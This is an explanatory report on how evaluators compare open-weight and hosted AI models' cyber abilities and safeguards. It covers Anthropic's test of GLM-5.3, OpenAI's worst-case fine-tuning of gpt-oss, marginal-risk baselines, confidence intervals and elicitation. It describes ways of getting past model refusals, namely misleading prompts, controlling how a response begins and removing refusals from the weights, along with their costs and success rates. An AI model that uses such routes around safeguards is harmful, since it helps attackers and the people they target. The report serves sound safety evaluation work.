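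Even with the misleading prompt, the test does not compare the models alone. In their summary, Fasano and colleagues don't name the Claude version or list its safeguards, and neither do Vonk and ITmedia. "Safeguarded" presumably means that the classifiers were on. The classifiers on Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5 block exploit development even for legitimate security professionals. If the ones in the test were similar, they could account for the whole result, because they would block the request whether or not the prompt was honest, however easily the model itself could be misled. The comparison is a fair guide to what a Claude customer and a GLM-5.3 downloader could each get with this kind of prompt. To find out whether Anthropic's refusal training is better than Z.ai's, the researchers would have had to repeat the test on Claude with its classifiers off.

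There is some evidence that the two companies' models differ less on plain requests. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 as released refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do.

The samples are also small. With 50 attempts, a rate of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 76%, and a rate of 92% has one of roughly 81% to 97%. Controlling how the response begins therefore worked better than the misleading prompt. But the interval for the altered weights starts at about 93%, so the test can't establish that altering the weights worked better still. All three rates also measure only whether the model went along with the request, which is far short of completing an attack. ITmedia similarly warns that the 100% rate applies to one condition and doesn't mean that attackers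 always defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards.

#### The price of removing refusals

Removing the refusals took Anthropic's team about 2,200 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), worth roughly $4,400. They estimated that a practiced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Vonk and ITmedia give the 2,200-hour figure for GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware gives it for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, so the price for the full model is uncertain.

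The change greatly reduced refusals but had little effect on ability. The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered copy refused about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of such requests, and ITmedia reports 12% on a third. The altered copy did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some of the cyber tests.

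For some tasks an attacker wouldn't need to alter the model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular set it in simulated networks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.2 had likewise refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. Weight access therefore helps an attacker most where a model's refusals are strong, and an evaluator who tests only one kind of request may badly misjudge how much it helps.

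### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had faced the problem a year earlier, when it was deciding whether to release its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal rates were the wrong evidence for that decision, because they measure the model as released and determined attackers would modify it. So the researchers tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could.

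They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much richer than the one who spends $1,200 on removing refusals, although both start from the same download.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then gave it specialised training in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions with a browser and a command line.

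They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a "helpful-only" version of o3, built to comply with requests, as a rough upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For hacking they used the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. Refusals therefore had little effect on either side of the comparison with o3. Anthropic's study has no equivalent of the helpful-only o3.

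#### Results in biology and hacking

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but some of its leads were within the margin of error.

The specialised training made almost no difference to hacking performance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the competition puzzles, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

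Testing gpt-oss with prompts alone would have been badly misleading in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. In hacking, the released model had never refused the test tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove.

The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Having the weights removes the model provider's limit on attempts, so a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for flaws on a private machine. Against a live system, so many failures would probably attract the target's attention.

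#### Who got the extra training

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models is uneven. They trained gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same for the other models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could be. This makes the comparison a cautious basis for the release decision. If gpt-oss is only slightly ahead even with the extra training, releasing it probably adds little risk. But the results can't establish that gpt-oss is more dangerous than Kimi K2, which might have improved just as much with the same training.

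Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk and still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

Anthropic's 2026 GLM-5.3 study is a partial successor. Fasano and colleagues removed the model's refusals and checked how much ability remained, but the published accounts describe no further training for harm. The study shows that a rival company can run this kind of test on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, whereas only OpenAI could have made a helpful-only version of o3.

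The 2025 findings are also a poor guide to current models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, whereas the models in OpenAI's study could not complete a simulated network unaided. The experiment would have to be repeated to find out how capable specialised training could make a current open-weight model.

### Whether these attacks should count

The main reason to count attacks that require the weights is that real attackers can use them, often without modifying the model themselves. Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. A criminal who downloads one of those copies doesn't have to spend time or money removing the model's refusals.

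Tom's Hardware objects that running the model is expensive. It estimates that renting the eight high-end GPUs required would cost about $30 an hour, and that producing 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models generate) would take 11 and a half days and cost $8,422. The total is probably too high, because it is based on an output of only 100 tokens a second, and such machines can usually serve many requests at once, which raises their output. The cost may still deter a bored teenager, but an organised criminal group could easily afford it.

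The main objection is that a test every open-weight model fails can't rank open-weight models. Once someone removed their refusals, both GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss complied with nearly everything, and there is little reason to expect other current models to do much better. If the attack succeeds close to 100% of the time on every open-weight model, and hosted models score zero because outsiders can't attempt it, the ranking only separates models that people can download from those they can't, which readers already knew. A developer that worked hard on refusals would also get the same score as one that did nothing.

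This is a good objection to a single combined score, but not to testing altered weights. Models that comply equally often after alteration may still differ in how much the alteration cost and how much ability they kept. Developers may be able to influence both, for example by making refusals harder to remove or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had little effect on its biology scores.

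#### Reporting each level of access separately

An evaluator can report one result for each level of access, with the effort and money it took. The table does this for the invented models Alder (hosted) and Birch (open-weight), and for Rowan, a second invented open-weight model. The percentages are the share of harmful requests that succeed. Each model can solve 50 of 100 hacking exercises before any alteration.

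| Attacker's access | Alder (hosted) | Birch (open-weight) | Rowan (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Control over how a response begins | Not offered | 85%, at no extra cost | 80%, at no extra cost |
| Refusals removed from the weights | Not available | 98%, for $1,000; solves 50 exercises | 98%, for $60,000; solves 30 exercises |
| Further training for harm | Not available | Solves 55 exercises, for $1 million | Solves 45 exercises, for $1 million |

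With prompts alone, Rowan looks almost as safe as Alder. With refusals removed, it ties with Birch at 98%, so a ranking based on that figure would place the two equally. But an attacker with $5,000 could afford to alter Birch's weights and not Rowan's. That attacker could still reach 80% on Rowan by controlling how its responses begin, so the high cost of altering its weights adds little protection while this cheaper attack remains possible.

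The entries for Alder must not be changed to zeros, because they record only that outsiders lack access, which remains true only while the developer keeps the weights secure. If someone stole the weights, Alder would need figures in those rows too, and only its developer can estimate those figures in advance. A full table would also include a row for people who have only an account with the open-weight developer. As The Next Web notes, Z.ai can protect its own hosted service, so its account holders may get less from the model than someone with an unprotected copy of the weights.

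Costs also help the evaluator judge which route an attacker would choose. If each attempt costs the same and failures are independent, then:

total cost = one-off cost + number of tasks × (cost per attempt ÷ success rate)

Suppose each attempt costs $10. With prompts alone, a successful task costs $25 on Birch and about $67 on Rowan. Controlling how the response begins lowers that to about $11.80 on Birch and $12.50 on Rowan. Altering the weights of either model lowers it only to about $10.20, so the $1,000 alteration of Birch pays for itself after about 640 tasks and the $60,000 alteration of Rowan after about 26,000. An attacker with a private copy and only a few tasks would therefore control how the response begins instead of altering the weights, so the relevant success rates for that attacker are 85% on Birch and 80% on Rowan. The 40% and 15% rates apply to someone who can only send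 prompts, for example through a hosting company that doesn't let users control how the response begins and adds no filter.

Once somebody posts an altered copy, the one-off cost falls to zero for everyone else, including people who could never have made the alteration themselves. Even Rowan's $60,000 would be an obstacle only until one person paid it and shared the result. Evaluators should therefore report the cost of altering the model, whether altered copies are already in circulation, and the date they checked.

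Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks includes several of the same factors. It covers how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic wrote the scale for unusual prompts, but an evaluator could apply it to altered weights. A copy posted online would get the highest score for ease of discovery. Anthropic may also raise a rating when no fix is likely soon, and nobody can fix a copy already on someone else's computer. But a technique that takes attackers no further than their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. By that rule, an altered model adds little if an equally capable one is already in circulation.

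Evaluators who lack the time or hardware to alter a large model can still publish results from prompts alone, provided they label them as CAISI did in its GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI tested no copies with their refusals removed, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A high lower bound is informative because attackers don't need to alter a model that already complies with most harmful requests after simple prompting. A low one is much less informative for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious cyber requests, but judging by what Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, an attacker with a few thousand dollars could probably have produced a copy that answered them.

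## Choosing the reference models and measuring the gap

An altered copy of GLM-5.2 creates a new danger only if an attacker could not already do as much with something else, such as another downloaded model, a jailbroken chatbot or ordinary hacking tools. Evaluators must therefore choose what to compare a model with, and they have made very different choices for the same model.

### Six baselines

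| Reference | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The best model available | How far is this model from the frontier? | GLM-5.3 and the newest American models |
| A model of similar price | What does a buyer get for the same money? | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini |
| A model of similar ability | How much later did this ability arrive, and what does it cost now? | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 |
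| An equally open model | What changes for people who already download models? | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 |
| The developer's previous model | What did the latest changes achieve? | GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 |
| No AI at all | Can people now do things they could not do before? | A model and a human expert on "The Last Ones" |

Comparing two open-weight models avoids most access problems, since a tester can run both on the same machines with no filter on either. Comparing a model with its developer's previous one can be cleaner still. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The reported score on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-building, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. No comparison with an American model could have isolated the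 effect of post-training, because the models differ in too many other ways. The jump also suggests that others with GLM-5.2's weights and enough data and money could have made a similar improvement.

Evaluators often leave out the no-AI baseline, partly because a proper test needs human participants. AISI, for example, estimated rather than measured the 20 hours that a human expert would need for "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack. Without a no-AI baseline, evaluators can overstate a model's contribution. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers working without models like Mythos can already find many of the bugs those models find. But a bug that a few experts could find in a week becomes a bigger problem when thousands of people can find it in an hour, so a no-AI baseline should record time and cost as well as success.

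### Marginal risk and the dispute over its baseline

The standard way to use these baselines in a release decision comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that analysts should assess the marginal risk of open-weight models relative to pre-existing technologies:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Their framework has six steps, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst specifies the threat model, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst next gives evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Existing defences can change the answer considerably. For example,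 a model that writes convincing scam emails adds less risk if mail filters catch them by the sender's address, whoever wrote the text.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. They also found that studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of the framework's steps and made its own assumptions. They assessed the evidence before models could build exploits on their own, but the method does not depend on that assessment.

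The subtraction requires a figure for what attackers could do without the release, and people disagree about which baseline to use. An earlier policy brief from the same researchers proposed either closed models or pre-existing technologies. The result can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose, for example, that an attacker with a newly released open-weight model can complete 40 out of 100 attack tasks.

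| Baseline | Tasks completed with it | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 30 |
| Hosted model, safeguards on | 15 | 25 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 30 | 10 |
| Hosted model, safeguards off | 70 | Nothing |

Someone who wants to restrict the release can compare it with the safeguarded hosted model and report that it adds 25 tasks. Fasano and colleagues make this kind of comparison for GLM-5.3 and conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Someone who favours openness can reply that attackers already have the older open-weight model, so the release adds only 10 tasks. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

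Attackers will use the best tool they can get, so the right baseline for a release decision is the highest figure among the models they can actually use, which is 30 in the example. The safeguarded hosted model would matter only if it helped attackers more than existing open-weight models did, and the version with safeguards off would matter only if attackers could reach it. This baseline in principle favours defenders of openness, but it doesn't always support their case. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a large increase even over another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% and had overtaken GLM-5.2 only weeks earlier.

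Always using the latest open-weight model as the baseline can hide the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about in their gpt-oss study. Evaluators can guard against this by also reporting a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do without AI on a stated date.

The subtraction also leaves out time. If another developer is about to release an equally capable model, holding a model back gains only the months until that release. Those months can still be valuable, because defenders with access to the best hosted models can use the time to find and fix flaws.

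### Three headlines for GLM-5.3

Between August and September 2026, three organisations reported on GLM-5.3's cyber abilities using three different reference points.

| Evaluator | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Anthropic's newest model | CyberGym: 84.5% against 83.8%. ExploitBench: 54.4% against 78.0% |
| CAISI, 17 September | The American frontier | About four months behind |
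| Anthropic, 29 September | Mythos Preview | Full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 |

Anthropic's and CAISI's results are consistent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 in August. A model that roughly matches the best American model of four months earlier is about four months behind the frontier. Anthropic's result sounds more alarming because Fasano and colleagues stressed that a dangerous ability had spread, while CAISI's estimate, as The Straits Times reported it, was of the gap that remained.

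Z.ai's figures are mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) highlighted the CyberGym score, which was 0.7 points higher than Anthropic's. CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and a model usually succeeds by producing an input that crashes the faulty program. With that many tasks, a simple 95% confidence interval for Z.ai's lead runs from about −1.9 to +3.3 points, so the two models are statistically tied.

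ExploitBench measures how far a model can get after crashing a program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found that the public models of the time routinely caused crashes but almost never took control of the program. CyberGym mostly tests the earlier stage, causing the crash, which many models have mastered. The eight models on Z.ai's card score between 77.2% and 84.5% on CyberGym, so no model could have shown much of a lead. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trails by almost 24 points. In the six-hour version of ExploitGym, another test of exploit-building, it solved 130 of 869 tasks, while Anthropic's model solved 247.

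It is unclear which Anthropic model this is. eWeek calls it Mythos 5, but Z.ai's card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" and doesn't explain the fallback. If a weaker model answered whenever Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, the scores would measure a product rather than a single model. But a score of 78.0% on ExploitBench is hard to reconcile with classifiers that block exploit development, so it may come from a version without them. Z.ai could have settled this by naming the version and its safeguards.

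A comparison is even weaker when the models take different tests. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. GPT-6 Astra is probably well ahead, but nobody can calculate its lead from these two results.

#### How different are 50 and 56?

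GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 12.2% of Anthropic's 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a lead of 1.5 percentage points for the older model. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of that lead would be:

√(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −3.1 to +6.1 points. Mythos Preview might be slightly worse than GLM-5.3, or it might succeed about 1.5 times as often. "Close" is a fair summary, but the result does not establish that the models are equal.

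The attempts were not independent, however. Each model had ten tries at each of 41 tasks. A model that can exploit a particular bug will tend to succeed several times, and one that can't will fail all ten. Ten tries at one bug therefore provide much less evidence about a model's general ability than one try at each of ten bugs. Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying the standard error by:

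√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tries per task, and ρ measures how similar the results on the same task are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). With ten tries and a ρ of 0.5, the interval widens to about −9 to +12 points. With a ρ of 1, the repeats add no information and the interval is about −13 to +16 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the simple one.

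Because both models attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can recover some precision by comparing them task by task, which removes the differences in difficulty that affect both. The benefit depends on whether the models succeed on the same tasks. Two invented cases show this, both using the real totals of 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, each out of 410 tries. In both cases, GLM-5.3 exploits five bugs in all ten tries and never exploits the rest. If Mythos Preview always exploits the same five and exploits a sixth in six of its ten tries, the interval for its lead is about −1 to +4 points. If Mythos Preview's successes are all on other bugs, the interval is about −14 to +17 points.

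The totals alone therefore can't give the right interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators publish the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. More tries per task also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a 164-question programming test where averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. But extra tries can't make up for too few tasks. For an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on other bugs, 80 bugs with five tries each would usually be better than 41 with ten.

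The success rate also depends heavily on whether a report counts successful attempts or exploited bugs. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of their 41 bugs, or 44%. A model that succeeded in about three of every ten attempts on 18 bugs, and never on the rest, would have roughly the 56 successes that Anthropic counted, or 14% of all attempts. Reporting one model's result by bugs and another's by attempts could therefore make two equally capable models appear to differ threefold.

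### A rival of similar price

Cost comparisons depend even more on the choice of rival, because an evaluator can nearly always find a model that is much dearer or much cheaper. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI used a rule to make that choice. It started with American models and removed any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was left. (CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek also used a single small American model for its cost comparison, as Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out.)

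V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI calculated the full cost of each task, including all the tokens the model used, but only for tasks both models solved. It left out two of its nine benchmarks, one because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores and the other because of technical problems in the GPT-5.4 mini run.

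The developers' price lists help explain the wide range.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the server has stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Whether V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the task. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for new input tokens, but much less for rereading stored ones. The following estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens. An agent task that rereads 2 million stored tokens, takes in 100,000 new ones and writes 50,000 would cost about $0.38 with V4 Pro and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. Answering a question about a long document, with 100,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, would cost about $0.21 with V4 Pro and $0.12 with GPT-5.4 mini.

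CAISI's rule is a demanding test of the claim that V4 Pro is good value, because it excludes expensive rivals. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar scores on AISI's cyber tasks. On tasks that both solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, a 45-fold difference. CAISI's result is useful to a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's is useful to an official who wants to know how far the price of a particular cyber ability has fallen.

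The rule also has weaknesses. CAISI does not define "significantly", so another evaluator might choose a different model. CAISI also judged similar performance using only public benchmarks, on which V4 Pro does comparatively well. If it had included its private ones, some cheaper American models might have qualified. A buyer who pays for every attempt needs the cost per success, but CAISI's costs cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures.

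### Putting models on one scale

To say that two models have similar ability overall, an evaluator has to combine results from tests of very different difficulty. CAISI adapts a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is:

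p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' results.

The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds:

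odds ratio = 10^(lead in points ÷ 400)

On this scale V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, with 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on that lead is √(28² + 28²), or about 40.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Odds ratio | Success of the stronger model on a task the weaker one solves half the time |
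|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro | 460 (420 to 500) | 14 (11 to 18) | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro | 199 (160 to 238) | 3.1 (2.5 to 3.9) | 76% |
| V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini | 51 (−3 to 105) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8) | 57% |

An odds ratio of 14 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times V4 Pro's, not that it solves 14 times as many tasks. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. V4 Pro's small lead over GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, which supports CAISI's decision to treat the two as similar in ability.

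The method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap. Fewer results mean a wider margin of error, which is why Kimi K3's cyber score, based on a single benchmark, was so uncertain. CAISI also used the method to estimate V4 Pro's result on its cyber benchmark, since the model had attempted only some of the tasks.

All this assumes that ability is one quantity and that the same tasks are hard for every model. V4 Pro fits that assumption badly because it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and much lower on cyber tasks. A score of 800 averages those strengths and weaknesses, and the confidence interval does not include the error from treating them as a single ability.

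### How the tests change the lag

Capability lag, the number of months between the releases of two equally capable models, depends heavily on which tests the evaluator uses. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well in April 2026 as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Most of that six-month disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show how.

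| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests in mathematics, science and software repair | 88% | 87% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's report left out the hacking, program-rewriting and abstract-reasoning tests. An evaluator who looked only at the other six would have found the models equal, even though V4 Pro was far behind on these three.

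One explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. PortBench is private and outsiders have had little access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so the gaps on those two tests fit his finding. But the hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro did badly on them too. The difficulty of the tests probably also contributed, since both models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, which left little room for a gap.

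CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. But the lag it measured depends on how it weighted the tests, and another reasonable weighting would give a shorter lag. CAISI weights five subjects equally, and weights the tests within each subject equally. Mathematics has three tests, while hacking and abstract reasoning have one each, so the single abstract-reasoning test counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. The three tests missing from DeepSeek's report carry half the total weight.

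The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap between the US and China, while CAISI shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. But Ihle, who works outside that government, found a similar lag on private tests, so the eight-month figure has better support than the claim that the gap is growing.

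A lag also applies only to the subjects tested. CAISI's matches put GLM-5.2's lag at six months overall and four months on cyber tasks. The six-month figure doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 narrowed V4 Pro's eight-month gap, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

### AISI's estimate for cyber abilities

AISI's mid-2026 study estimated the lag of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as analysing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. The second was a set of simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack.

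| Model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Closest match on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months, because V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than a model that was seven months older and not among the leaders when it came out.

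The networks probably show a longer lag because small weaknesses add up over a long attack. Suppose one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95%, and a single failure ends the attack. The models look almost equal on one step, but over 32 steps the first finishes about 52% of the time and the second about 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but they also have to keep track of a plan over millions of tokens, which narrow tasks don't test.

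GLM-5.2 seems to have a more specific weakness than a general difficulty with long tasks. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It may have lacked one skill that step 12 required or lost track of the attack, but AISI could not tell which from the step counts. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. However, for an official worried about unattended attacks on companies, the network tests are closer to the real threat.

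AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. That would make the true lag a little shorter.

### Dates and distances

Every lag also depends on which dates the evaluator counts. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and Z.ai finishes and releases an equal one in August, the lag is four months by release date and seven by completion date. The longer figure better measures who leads in research. For defenders, the lag that matters starts when they get access to the stronger model and ends when attackers can download an equal one. Defenders first got access to Mythos Preview in its limited release in April, and GLM-5.3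 became available to download two weeks after Z.ai announced it.

Evaluators can therefore estimate different lags for the same model. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different collections of tests, so neither refutes the other. A planner who needs one figure should use the shorter lag, because overestimating the time available is the worse error.

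A lag in months also leaves out how far the frontier has moved in the meantime. In June, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only on several conditions, including that Mythos-class models be ignored. Mythos Preview had come out two months before GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. It didn't affect GLM-5.2's lag, which is counted from Opus 4.6, the model GLM-5.2 matched.

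The pace of progress, measured in CAISI's points, can vary widely. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the best American score in CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation rose from roughly 800 to 999, or about 33 points a month. By April, GPT-5.5 had reached 1260, a rise of about 130 points a month. A model two months behind in April 2026 was therefore further behind in ability than one six months behind in February. Evaluators who publish a lag should also give the gap in points, since the gap can grow several times over while the lag stays at four months.

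## Giving every model a fair chance in capability tests

A gap in points or months between two models means little if the tester brought out the full ability of only one. Testers can lower a model's score by accident, for example by cutting its answers short or giving it tools it handles badly, and the score then looks the same as a weak model's. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's full ability. Open-weight models usually need more elicitation because the developer of a hosted model has already done some of it.

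### Serving the model and setting its options

A tester who runs an open-weight model must first decide how precisely to store its weights. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which fill roughly 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 750 at 8 bits. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold only the smaller version. Quantisation, or reducing the precision, saves money but introduces rounding errors. Hugging Face lists 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3, and a score for "GLM-5.3" could come from any of them.

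CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It then checked its installation by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published results, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). It reproduced Z.ai's scores. If its scores had been well below Z.ai's, CAISI would have known to look for a fault in its installation before concluding that the model was weak.

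This check takes little effort, and every tester who serves an open-weight model should run it. But both tests consist of short questions, so they would miss a fault that appears only when an agent works for hours, such as garbled tool commands. Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2 at the time, so CAISI had nothing to reproduce in the subject that mattered most. A mismatch can also mean that the developer exaggerated its results.

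Some wrong settings are visible in a model's output. Answers that stop mid-sentence suggest that the length limit is too low, and an agent that keeps repeating its own work may have lost its earlier reasoning between turns. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for both settings, and for randomness and reasoning effort. A wrong effort setting can go unnoticed. GLM-5.3 accepts "low", "high" and "max", and any other value gives "max", according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. A tester who asked every model for "medium" effort would unknowingly compare GLM-5.3 at maximum effort with other models at medium.

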